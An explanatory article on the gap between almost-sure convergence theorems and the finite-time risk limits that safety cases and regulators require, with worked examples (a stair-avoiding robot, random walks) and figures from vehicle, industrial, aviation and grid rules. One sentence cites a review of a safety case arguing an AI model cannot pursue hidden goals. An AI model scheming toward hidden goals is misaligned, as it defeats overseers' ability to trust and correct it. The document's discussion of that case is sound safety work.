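# Almost-sure convergence and bounded-time guarantees in safety cases for autonomous systems

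## What do "with probability one" and "safety case" mean?

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around an office building with a staircase on every floor. Its makers might say that "it will almost surely learn to avoid the stairs" and that "the chance that it falls down the stairs this year is below one in a million". The first claim is a *limit guarantee*, which describes behaviour as time goes to infinity. Mathematicians who study learning, planning and control prove many results of this kind. Safety engineers and regulators ask for claims like the second, a *bounded-time guarantee*, which gives a probability for a stated period.

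### Probability one

If you toss a fair coin forever, the outcome is the whole endless sequence of heads and tails. One possible outcome is heads every time. Its probability is zero, because the chance of n heads in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which drops below any positive number as n grows. Tails therefore turns up at some point with probability one, even though a sequence with no tails is possible.

An event happens *almost surely*, or with probability one, when the outcomes in which it fails have a total probability of zero. The term includes "almost" because such outcomes may still exist, and the event is certain only if there are none.

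For a safety engineer, the endless run of tosses matters much more than the exceptional outcomes, which together have probability zero and so add nothing to any calculation of risk. If the tossing stops after ten tosses, the probability of all heads is 1 in 1,024, so the probability that tails has turned up is high but less than one.

### Two kinds of convergence

Now take a sequence of random quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, one for each toss or each trip of the robot. Once the outcome ω is fixed, the sequence is an ordinary list of numbers, and it either settles to a limit or does not. The textbook section *Almost Sure Convergence* has a small example in which a single coin toss decides the whole list. After heads the list runs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1; after tails it swings between −1 and 1 for ever. That sequence converges to 1 with probability one half. *Almost-sure convergence*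 to a limit X requires the probability to be one:

P( { ω : Xₙ(ω) → X(ω) as n → ∞ } ) = 1

The standard example is the fraction of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, which converges almost surely to 1/2 by the strong law of large numbers. Some sequences are exceptions (repeating heads, heads, tails forever gives 2/3), but the set of all exceptions has probability zero.

For the robot, let Xₙ be 1 if it strays onto the stairs on trip n and 0 if it does not. A list of zeros and ones settles to 0 only if every entry is 0 from some point on. So "it will almost surely learn to avoid the stairs" means that, with probability one, there is a last trip on which the robot strays, but it doesn't specify which trip.

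*Convergence in probability* is a weaker property. It requires that, for every tolerance ε > 0,

P( |Xₙ − X| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

The fraction of heads has this property too. The chance that it lies outside the range 0.49 to 0.51 is about 76% after 100 tosses and about 4% after 10,000. Almost-sure convergence always implies convergence in probability, but the reverse fails, and a row of bent coins shows why. Suppose that coin n lands heads with probability 1/n, independently of the others, and let Xₙ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance of heads on toss n shrinks to zero, so Xₙ converges to 0 in probability. But the chance of seeing no heads at all from toss m to toss N is

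(m−1)/m × m/(m+1) × … × (N−1)/N = (m−1)/N

and this goes to zero as N grows, however late the starting point m. Heads never stops for good. After the first thousand tosses, each single toss has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads, yet the chance of at least one head between toss 1,001 and toss 1,000,000 is 99.9%. A robot that strayed onto the stairs with these chances would look safe on any given trip and would go on straying for ever.

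Durham University's *Convergence of random variables* states that a sequence of independent coins of this kind converges almost surely if and only if the chances of heads add up to a finite total. If the chance of heads on toss n is 1/n, the total is infinite, so the sequence does not converge almost surely. If the chance is 1/n², the total is finite, and the probability of at least one head from toss 1,001 onwards is 1 in 1,001.

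What separates the two kinds of convergence is how much of the future they cover at once. Convergence in probability looks at one late trip at a time. Almost-sure convergence is equivalent, as UC Santa Cruz's *Modes of convergence for sequences of random variables* (2017) puts it in symbols, to a condition on all remaining trips together:

P( sup over j ≥ n of |Xⱼ − X| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

Here "sup" is, in effect, the worst deviation from trip n onwards. The condition depends on both the chance of trouble on each trip and how the trips are connected. Suppose a machine draws one random number U between 0 and 1 at the start, and coin n shows heads exactly when U ≤ 1/n. Each coin still has a 1/n chance of heads, but heads now stops for good once n exceeds 1/U, so this sequence does converge almost surely. Similarly, two robots with the same chance of straying on each trip can have quite different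 long-run records if one makes mistakes independently on each trip and the other has a single hidden flaw that may or may not disappear quickly.

### The safety case

The sentence about one year and one in a million belongs in a *safety case*, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Those rules require manufacturers to make a safety case.

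A safety case can succeed even if some risk remains. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the aim as a defensible argument that the remaining risk is low enough for society to accept.

In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build a safety case from claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim asserts that the system has some property. The top claim, typically "the system is acceptably safe", is too vague to test, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim that the writer asserts without justification. An invented and much shortened case for the robot might contain the following.

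| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot is acceptably safe in this building |
| Top claim, made precise | The chance of a fall down the stairs in one year of normal use is below one in a million |
| Sub-claims | The sensors detect a stair edge from two metres away; the robot stops within one metre; both remain true after software updates |
| Assumptions | The floors are dry; nobody carries the robot to another building |
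| Evidence | Brake tests, sensor logs, a mathematical proof about the control software |

Two of the reasoning steps that Bloomfield and colleagues list matter especially for theorems. "Concretion" gives a vague claim a precise meaning, as in the second row of the table. "Calculation or proof" establishes a claim by mathematics, and a convergence theorem would enter a safety case at this step, if at all. Their top-level template also splits the argument by time. The system must meet its safety requirements on the day of deployment and continue to meet them in service.

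An assessor looks for reasons to doubt the case, called *defeaters*. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two sorts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log entry that shows the robot halfway down a staircase. An undercutting defeater weakens the grounds for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, the testers may have run every brake test on carpet when the building has polished stone floors. The assessor may also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance methods, recommends that the writers of a case look for defeaters themselves and record how they answered each one, to guard against confirmation bias.

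An assessor can challenge a proof in the same way. If the mathematics is right, there can be no rebutting defeater against the theorem itself, but an undercutting one is easy to find, because every theorem has assumptions and the assessor can ask whether the building satisfies them.

### Deadline claims and horizon claims

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to show with a "100% guarantee" that a system with machine-learning components meets a requirement. They recommend that the requirement state a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible. For safety over time, a threshold needs a time and a probability, which can be combined in two ways.

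A *deadline claim* is about something that has to happen, such as the robot coming to a halt after its sensors detect a stair edge. Let τ be the time that this takes. The claim is that the event happens by time t, except with probability at most δ:

P( τ ≤ t ) ≥ 1 − δ

A *horizon claim* is about something that must not happen. Let σ be the time of the first harmful event, here a fall. The claim is that no such event happens during a period of length T, except with probability at most δ:

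P( σ ≤ T ) ≤ δ

The inequalities point in opposite directions because an early halt is good and an early fall is bad. The limits on t, T and δ are a matter for regulators and standards. Many safety cases need both kinds of claim, because the horizon claim often depends on a deadline claim holding many times. Suppose the robot approaches a stair edge 1,000 times a year and falls only if it fails to stop in time. The chance of at least one fall in the year is then at most 1,000 times the chance of a late stop on a single approach, whether or not the approaches are independent. For this bound to keep the yearly chance of a fall below one in a million, the chance of a late stop on each approach must be below one in a billion.

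Engineers often state a horizon claim as a *hazard rate*, the probability of a harmful failure per unit of operating time, given that none has happened so far. If the hazard rate has a constant value λ, then

P( σ ≤ T ) = 1 − e^(−λT)

which is very close to λT when λT is small. For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, one in a million per year corresponds to a hazard rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The conversion depends on the rate staying constant. A robot that is still learning has a changing hazard rate, and λT then gives way to the rate added up over the whole period.

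The sentence about learning can go into the same notation. Let L be the number of the last trip on which the robot strays onto the stairs. "It will almost surely learn to avoid the stairs" becomes

P( L < ∞ ) = 1

This looks like a deadline claim with δ equal to zero and an infinite deadline. No safety engineer would accept that deadline, even though the probability is higher than any would ask for.

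### Probability and confidence

The figure "one in a million" describes the robot and its building, not how sure the assessor is of the figure. Here, *probability* means the chance of the event, and *confidence* means the assessor's degree of belief that a claim about that chance is true (statisticians also use "confidence" for a property of interval estimates, which is a different idea). Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has just found a bent coin in the street may both put the chance of heads at one half, but only the first has good reason to be confident in that number. If p is the true chance of a fall this year, a full statement includes both probability and confidence, as in "p is below one in a million, and the assessor is 99% confident of this".

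The two numbers do not behave alike, and a small confidence gap can swamp a small probability. Suppose that the assessor is 99% confident that p is at most one in a million and can say nothing about p in the remaining 1% of cases, perhaps because those are the cases in which an assumption of the argument is false. In the worst case the robot is then sure to fall. Averaged over the assessor's uncertainty, the chance of a fall could be as high as

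0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or about one in a hundred. Real assessors can usually say something about the bad cases, so the figure is an upper limit and not an estimate. It does show that a tiny δ is worth little until someone has dealt with the doubts around it.

No settled method exists for doing so. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect most cases to handle it qualitatively, by answering defeaters until none seems significant. Some cases leave the matter out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to pursue hidden goals, and finds no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed. It recommends that reviewers ask every developer to assess confidence in the top claim, or at least to list the parts the developer thinks are weakest.

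A mathematical proof is attractive in a safety case because, once other people have checked it, very little doubt remains about the reasoning, less than most test campaigns leave. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates doubt about the logic of a case from doubt about its evidence and about the world in which the system will operate. A theorem deals directly only with the logic. A convergence theorem also does not specify t, T or δ. It is therefore an open question whether a theorem that the robot will almost surely learn to avoid the stairs can still serve as evidence that its chance of falling down them this year is below one in a million.

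## What limits on risk and time do regulators and standards set?

A theorem can't serve as evidence for a claim until the claim is defined, and for most autonomous systems, regulators and standards bodies help define it. Their requirements cover finite periods, such as a vehicle's service life, an hour of flight or the ten seconds a driver gets to take back control. Some requirements attach a probability to the period, but most of the newest rules for driverless vehicles do not.

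### Driverless vehicles

The UN forum adopted the global rules on 24 June 2026 as two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries approve vehicles differently. In the European Union an authority tests and approves a vehicle type before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Besides the safety case, both texts require a *safety management system* (the manufacturer's audited procedures for handling safety from design to scrapping) and monitoring of the vehicles in service. UN News reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the wait is longer for Regulation No. 185. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

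Neither text appears to contain a numerical limit on risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that the January 2026 draft sets no "objective and quantitative performance requirements". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarises later changes to Regulation No. 185, which concern numbering, fallback and data recording, and mentions no risk figure or confidence level. The drafts do contain other numbers, such as a braking threshold of 4 m/s². The omission of a risk limit was deliberate, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

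What the rules contain instead is a comparison. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. As a horizon claim, this reads

P( σ ≤ T ) for the system ≤ P( σ ≤ T ) for such a driver

and the right-hand side has no value until someone decides which drivers count as competent and careful and how often they crash. Another clause of the draft is stricter than any number. It requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Read literally, that sets δ to zero for every T. The safety case brings the demand back within reach, because it has to show only that the remaining risk lies below the threshold of "unreasonable risk".

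In spring 2026, the European Commission proposed changes that would both remove and add statistical advice in the unofficial guidance that accompanies the texts (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes in tests of the fallback response. Another encouraged manufacturers to provide calculations that explain how many people took part in their tests.

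European Union law gives an "indicative" figure for acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. It appears in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and automated valet parking. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and it requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria. The footnote to that requirement gives the figure as an example, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and lets the manufacturer use other metrics if they show an absence of unreasonable risk. It gives no confidence level for the figure, although the application form has a heading for the uncertainty of the results. The European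 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the annex that contains the footnote.

To turn the figure into a horizon claim, let N be the number of deaths in T hours. The chance of at least one death can never exceed the expected number of deaths, so

P( σ ≤ T ) = P( N ≥ 1 ) ≤ E[N] = 10⁻⁷ × T

whether or not the deaths are independent. For one vehicle that runs 2,000 hours a year, the bound is 1 in 5,000 per year. Now take 1,500 such vehicles, which is the most of one type that EU law lets a manufacturer register each year under its small-series scheme. Together they run three million hours, the expected number of deaths is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26% if deaths occur singly and at a constant rate. A manufacturer that met the target exactly would therefore have roughly a one in four chance of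 a fatal accident in its first full year. (The hours are invented; the limit of 1,500 is real.)

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. The draft statement of 2026 describes how a vehicle should behave but sets no target rate.

In the United States, federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which fits badly with a rule built around a safety case. NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, asked for comments on the UN draft in January. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides through its own process what to incorporate, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.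 NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. A summary at GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the safety case among the possible chapters, with comments open until 31 July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. American industry has its own standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which lists in detail what a case for an autonomous product should address but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer.

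China is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the drafting body in January that the Chinese version contains additional and more detailed provisions.

### Failure rates for machines, aircraft and power grids

Engineers in older industries work with explicit numbers. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as the controller that shuts a valve when pressure in a tank rises too high. It sorts these functions into four *safety integrity levels*. If a function has to act no more than once a year, its level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. If it has to act more often, or continuously, its level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

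| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column gives deadline claims. A valve at the weak end of level 2 must close within the time t that the plant allows, except with probability δ = 0.01. If the valve is needed once every five years on average, the chance that it fails to close in time in a given year is at most 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. The right-hand column gives the λ of a horizon claim directly.

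The figures in the middle column are averages, and the risk is higher just before a test. An idle valve can develop a fault that nobody notices until the next test, so the chance that it is faulty grows roughly in proportion to the time since the last one. If that chance averages 1 in 100 over the year, it is about 1 in 50 on the day before the valve's annual test.

For the delivery robot with the staircases, the limit of one in a million per year came to a hazard rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. IEC 61508 does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single electronic safety system. If every dangerous failure leads to a fall, the robot's makers would need a second, independent safeguard, such as a gate across the stairs.

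Aviation authorities also use the figure 10⁻⁹, but for a different event, a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft. The certification rules require any such condition to be "extremely improbable", which the official guidance interprets as an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The guidance derives this figure from accident history. Serious accidents occurred about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Dividing that by an assumed hundred or so potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

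So the limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher. The European figure for driverless vehicles is also 10⁻⁷, but it covers deaths rather than catastrophic system failures, and a single airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

Electricity planners state their limits as a *loss-of-load expectation*, the expected time per year in which supply falls short of demand. Many North American planners use one day in ten years. If D is the number of days with a shortfall in a year, this means E[D] ≤ 0.1, and by the same step as for deaths

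P( at least one shortfall in a year ) ≤ 0.1

Britain set its standard at three hours a year, and that figure does not convert. A grid with one three-hour shortfall every winter and a grid with thirty hours of shortfall in one winter out of ten both meet it exactly. In the first, the chance of a shortfall in any given year is 1, and in the second it is 0.1. An expectation limits the total amount of harm over many years and can leave the chance of harm in one year almost unconstrained. (Nor does a shortfall always mean a blackout, because operators have emergency measures to use first.)

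### Deadlines

Road vehicles have deadlines at several time scales, the shortest of which come from ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles. Its *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The standard sets no common value, so designers work out the interval for each hazard. Suppose a steering sensor fault could make a car leave its lane after 200 milliseconds. If the car takes 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and 100 to switch to a backup, it meets the deadline with 50 milliseconds to spare.

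In the notation of a deadline claim, τ is the time to detect and react, and t is 200 milliseconds. The standard deals with δ separately, through targets for hardware. For the most demanding class of function, at least 99% of the relevant hardware failure rate must be harmless or covered by a safety mechanism, and dangerous random hardware failures must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The two targets fit together. If the hardware develops faults at 10⁻⁶ per hour in total and the mechanisms miss 1% of them, the dangerous rate is

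10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

which sits right at the limit. A deadline claim with a modest δ can thus support a demanding horizon claim, provided that the events that start the clock are rare.

The European rules for fully automated vehicles contain a deadline that a reader can recompute. When another vehicle cuts in front, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the *time to collision*, at the moment of the cut-in, is at least

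v / 2b + d + r/2

where v is the difference in speed, b the maximum braking deceleration, d the delay before braking begins and r the time that the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is there because a vehicle that sheds a speed v at a constant rate b covers v²/2b metres, and time to collision is distance divided by speed. The last term treats the build-up of braking as a delay of half its length. The regulation assumes b = 6 m/s², d = 0.1 seconds and r = 0.3 seconds for vehicles with seated, belted passengers. At a speed difference of 60 km/h the result is 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, which may brake at only 2.4 m/s², it is 3.63 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in.

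This requirement implies that the automated vehicle must reach full braking within a deadline of d + r, or 0.4 seconds. The regulation gives no δ. The vehicle "shall" avoid the collision whenever the stated conditions hold.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a human must stay available to take over. When the system needs the driver, it issues a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the system may start to stop the car no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, except in a severe failure. The ten seconds produce two claims at once. The driver should respond by then, which is a deadline claim:

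P( driver responds within 10 s ) ≥ 1 − δ

And the system has to keep driving safely in the meantime, which is a horizon claim with a very short horizon:

P( harmful event within 10 s of the demand ) ≤ δ′

The regulation sets the time but doesn't specify either probability. If the driver doesn't respond, the car also needs time to stop, which adds just over 4 seconds from 60 km/h at a steady deceleration of 4 m/s². It comes to rest about 14 seconds and 200 metres after the demand, so the second claim needs a horizon of about 14 seconds, not 10.

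A table makes the gaps easier to see. The last column uses 2,000 operating hours where the limit is a rate.

| Limit | Event | In common notation | Over 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU footnote on driverless vehicles | A death | P(σ ≤ T) ≤ 10⁻⁷ T | 1 in 5,000 |
| IEC 61508, level 3, weak end | Dangerous failure of one safety function | P(σ ≤ T) ≤ 10⁻⁷ T | 1 in 5,000 |
| Aviation guidance | One catastrophic failure condition | P(σ ≤ T) ≤ 10⁻⁹ T | 1 in 500,000 |
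| North American grid planning | A day with a supply shortfall | P(σ ≤ 1 year) ≤ 0.1 | Not a rate per operating hour |
| UN driverless rules | Harm, compared with a careful driver | P(σ ≤ T) ≤ an unstated value | No figure |
| EU cut-in rule | Full braking | P(τ ≤ 0.4 s) ≥ 1 − δ, δ unstated | Not a rate |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver's response | P(τ ≤ 10 s) ≥ 1 − δ, δ unstated | Not a rate |

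Each row has a finite time, either stated or left as T for the operator to set. Vehicle rules tend to give deadlines as a precise time with no probability, and limits on harm as a comparison or a hedged number.

### Numbers or described behaviour?

People who favour numerical targets argue that without one, an assessor cannot definitively refute a manufacturer's claim that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. If the manufacturer instead claimed that the vehicle would cause no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, ten deaths in the first million hours would refute the claim. A numerical limit can also be divided, as the aviation authorities divided theirs among a hundred failure conditions, so that the team building the brakes knows its share of the allowed risk.

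The objection is that the number implies more knowledge than anyone has. A test fleet of 100 vehicles, each running 2,000 hours a year, would need 50 years to cover the ten million hours in which the EU target allows one death. The strictness of the limit also depends on the unit. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle that averages 15 km/h may cause one death per 150 million kilometres, and a motorway coach at 100 km/h one per billion. Measured by distance, the limit is nearly seven times as strict for the coach. An overall rate can also hide uneven risk, since a vehicle could meet the limit while being much safer than human drivers on main roads but more dangerous outside schools.

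Criteria for behaviour avoid some of this. An inspector can stage a cut-in at 60 km/h and watch whether the vehicle stops, without needing ten million hours of driving. But staged tests can miss dangerous situations. Suppose a vehicle passes every listed test, but one unlisted situation arises once in a million hours and always ends in a death. The vehicle's fatality rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the EU figure, even though its test record is perfect. Criteria for behaviour can also be hard to check. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials reviewing Regulation No. 185 in September 2026 found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them.

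The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tries to use both in its guidance on the EU regulation. A manufacturer first shows that the vehicle meets the explicit requirements. It then estimates the remaining risk in situations that the requirements do not cover, adds up the estimates and compares the total with a threshold. The authority can see which situations contribute most to the total, which partly answers the worry about schools. The method is weakest at estimating the risk from situations that nobody thought of. To reduce these omissions, the JRC proposes generating scenarios systematically by combining road layouts, manoeuvres and hazards, and including even the implausible ones in the calculation, although this cannot show that nothing has been missed.

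Another compromise is to set numerical limits on events more common than deaths. In October 2026 the Commission presented research on indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, using American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance indicator separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Data on such events accumulate quickly, but a limit on close following would limit deaths only if the two are related in the same way for machine drivers as for human drivers.

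In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026), a researcher at Lund University, argues that the EU framework defers the uncertainties from approval to surveillance after sale, which makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. A firmer number in the footnote would not change that by itself, because an assessor would still have no way to establish before launch that a system meets it.

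Still, the objections to numerical targets are mostly objections to using them alone. Aviation has for decades combined its 10⁻⁹ target with a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. Its assessors do not assign a failure probability to software, but judge it by how rigorously its makers developed and checked it. A driverless vehicle depends much more heavily on software, much of it learned from data, so a target of 10⁻⁷ for the whole vehicle includes the software failures that aviation does not quantify. A manufacturer that adopts this target should therefore state how confident it is that the vehicle meets it, but the EU footnote does not require this.

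## Is an almost-sure guarantee sufficient, or necessary, for bounded risk?

A proof that a system will almost surely behave well eventually is not sufficient for a bounded-time guarantee, because the system could still have any level of risk over the finite periods that regulators set. Such a proof is not necessary either, since a system that is certain to fail eventually can still meet a strict risk limit throughout its working life.

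### An unknown time

The earlier condition on all remaining trips together can be rewritten so that it looks very like a bounded-time guarantee. The sequence Xₙ converges almost surely to X if and only if, for every tolerance ε > 0 and every failure probability δ > 0, there is a number N such that

P( |Xₙ − X| > ε for some n ≥ N ) ≤ δ

To prove this, fix ε and let A_N be the event that at least one deviation above ε occurs at or after step N. These events shrink as N grows, since a deviation at or after step 1,001 is also at or after step 1,000. The outcomes in every A_N are those in which deviations above ε never stop. If the sequence converges almost surely, these outcomes have probability zero. The probabilities of a shrinking sequence of events tend to the probability of their intersection, so P(A_N) tends to zero and is at most δ for some N.

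The reverse direction assumes that a suitable N exists for every ε and δ. The outcomes in which deviations above ε never stop lie inside every A_N, so their probability is at most δ for every δ, and is therefore zero. The same argument applies to ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This gives countably many exceptional sets of probability zero, so their union also has probability zero. In every other outcome, the sequence eventually stays within each tolerance, so it converges.

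*A finitary Kronecker's lemma and large deviations in the Strong Law* (2024) links this equivalence to Egorov's theorem and uses the term "rate of almost sure convergence" for a function that takes ε and δ and returns N. The proof above doesn't produce such a function. It shows only that N exists, because a sequence that tends to zero must eventually drop below δ.

N can be extremely large. The machine described earlier draws one random number U between 0 and 1 and shows heads on toss n exactly when U ≤ 1/n. The chance of any heads from toss N onwards is 1/N, so N = 100 is enough for δ = 0.01. If the rule from the third toss on is instead U ≤ 1/ln n, heads still almost surely stops, but the chance of any heads from toss N onwards is 1/ln N. To get that down to 0.01, N has to be e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which would take some 10²⁷ years to reach at a billion tosses a second.

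### The steps before the limit

A limit also places no restriction on the first N steps. Changing the first million values of a convergent sequence does not change its limit. Suppose a delivery robot falls down the stairs on each of its first million trips and never falls again. It has a last bad trip, so it satisfies P(L < ∞) = 1, as does a robot that never falls.

The same trick gives a short proof that no bound on risk follows from the limit alone. Choose any period T long enough for one trip and any probability p between 0 and 1. Suppose that the factory tosses a biased coin for each robot. With probability p the robot falls on its first trip, and after that trip no robot ever strays again. Every robot from this factory almost surely learns to avoid the stairs, and

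P( σ ≤ T ) = p

Since p could have been anything, including 1, the limit guarantee alone cannot show that the chance of a fall this year is below one in a million, or below any other number less than 1.

If the makers can find N, which requires further assumptions about how the robot learns, they know that the chance it strays on trip N or any later trip is at most δ, however long it runs. This gives them a horizon claim of unlimited length, but only from trip N onwards. For earlier trips, they need some other protection, such as a gate across the stairs or a simulator for the robot to learn in.

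### A random walk home

Deadline claims have the same problem. Imagine a robot that has lost its map in a very long corridor. Starting from its dock, it moves one tile left or right at each step with equal probability, and τ is the first step on which it is back at the dock. It can only be back after an even number of steps. *A Summary of the Simple Symmetric Random Walk on the Line* (2023) gives the exact chance that it has not returned by step 2n:

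P( τ > 2n ) = C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ ≈ 1/√(πn)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n.

The first step is to count the walks that stay to the right of the dock for all 2n steps. Each begins with a step to tile 1 and reaches some tile x after 2n − 1 more steps. Some walks from 1 to x do touch the dock. Swapping left and right in each of these up to the first touch turns it into a walk from −1 to x, and every walk from −1 to x arises in this way exactly once. The number of walks that avoid the dock is therefore the number from 1 to x minus the number from −1 to x. When these differences are added over x = 2, 4, 6 and so on, every term cancels except the number of walks of 2n − 1 steps that end one tile to the right of where they began, which is C(2n − 1, n). Doubling this to include the walks on the left gives C(2n, n). Since there are 4ⁿ equally likely walks in all, the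 probability of avoiding the dock for 2n steps is C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, which is approximately 1/√(πn) by Stirling's approximation.

Since 1/√(πn) tends to zero, the robot returns to its dock with probability one. The time its owner must allow depends heavily on how sure the owner wants to be that the robot will be back by then.

| Allowed chance of no return | Steps needed | Time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
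| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | about 64 | 6 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | about 6,400 | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 640,000 | 18 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 2,000 years |

Each tenfold cut in δ multiplies the wait by a hundred. Half of all walks return to the start within two steps, yet the average return time is infinite. The average equals the sum of P(τ > k) over all k, and this sum diverges because its terms shrink only like 1/√k. An engineer who timed a few dozen returns would see mostly short ones and might set the deadline far too early.

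After the robot gets home it can set out again, so it almost surely returns infinitely often. Even this guarantee is little help over a fixed period. The arcsine law in the same summary implies that a long walk has an even chance of not returning during its second half. If the robot wanders for a year, there is about a 50% chance that it doesn't return to the dock after June.

### "Eventually" and "never"

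Computer scientists met this difference when they began to prove things about programs that run forever. Leslie Lamport described two classes of property in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined both precisely. The paper treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A *safety property* is that some bad thing never happens. Every execution that violates it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A *liveness property* is that some good thing eventually happens, and every finite opening part has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

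A finite record can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. A single logged fall refutes "the robot never falls". No log can refute or confirm "the robot strays only finitely often", because a robot that has strayed ten thousand times might never stray again, and one with a clean record might go on to stray infinitely often.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. No finite record can refute "the robot eventually halts after it detects an edge", but "the robot halts within two seconds" is false as soon as two seconds pass without a halt. Deadline claims and horizon claims both give the probability of an event that a finite record settles, so testers can count how often the event happens. If 1,000 robots run for a year, the number that fall is evidence about P(σ ≤ T). Testers can't make a comparable count for P(L < ∞), because nobody can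 tell from the logs which robots have strayed for the last time.

An almost-sure guarantee can therefore be very strong or very weak, depending on the property it covers. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a neural-network-controlled system almost-surely safe if, with probability one, it never enters an unsafe state. This is a safety property, and guaranteeing it makes P(σ ≤ T) zero for every T, which is sufficient for any horizon claim. A convergence theorem instead guarantees a liveness property with probability one, which gives no horizon claim.

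Many requirements combine the two classes. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a program always gives the right answer splits into "never stops with a wrong answer" and "eventually stops". They also prove that if a system has more than one state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, one claim could be "either the robot never falls, or it ends up parked for ever at the east dock", and the other could be the same claim about the west dock. No finite record refutes either claim, because a robot that has fallen could still be carried to the dock in that claim. But it can't stay at both docks for ever, so the two claims together mean that it never falls, which a single fall refutes. An assessor who looks for test evidence against each claim separately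 could therefore miss evidence that refutes the pair.

### Machines that are sure to fail

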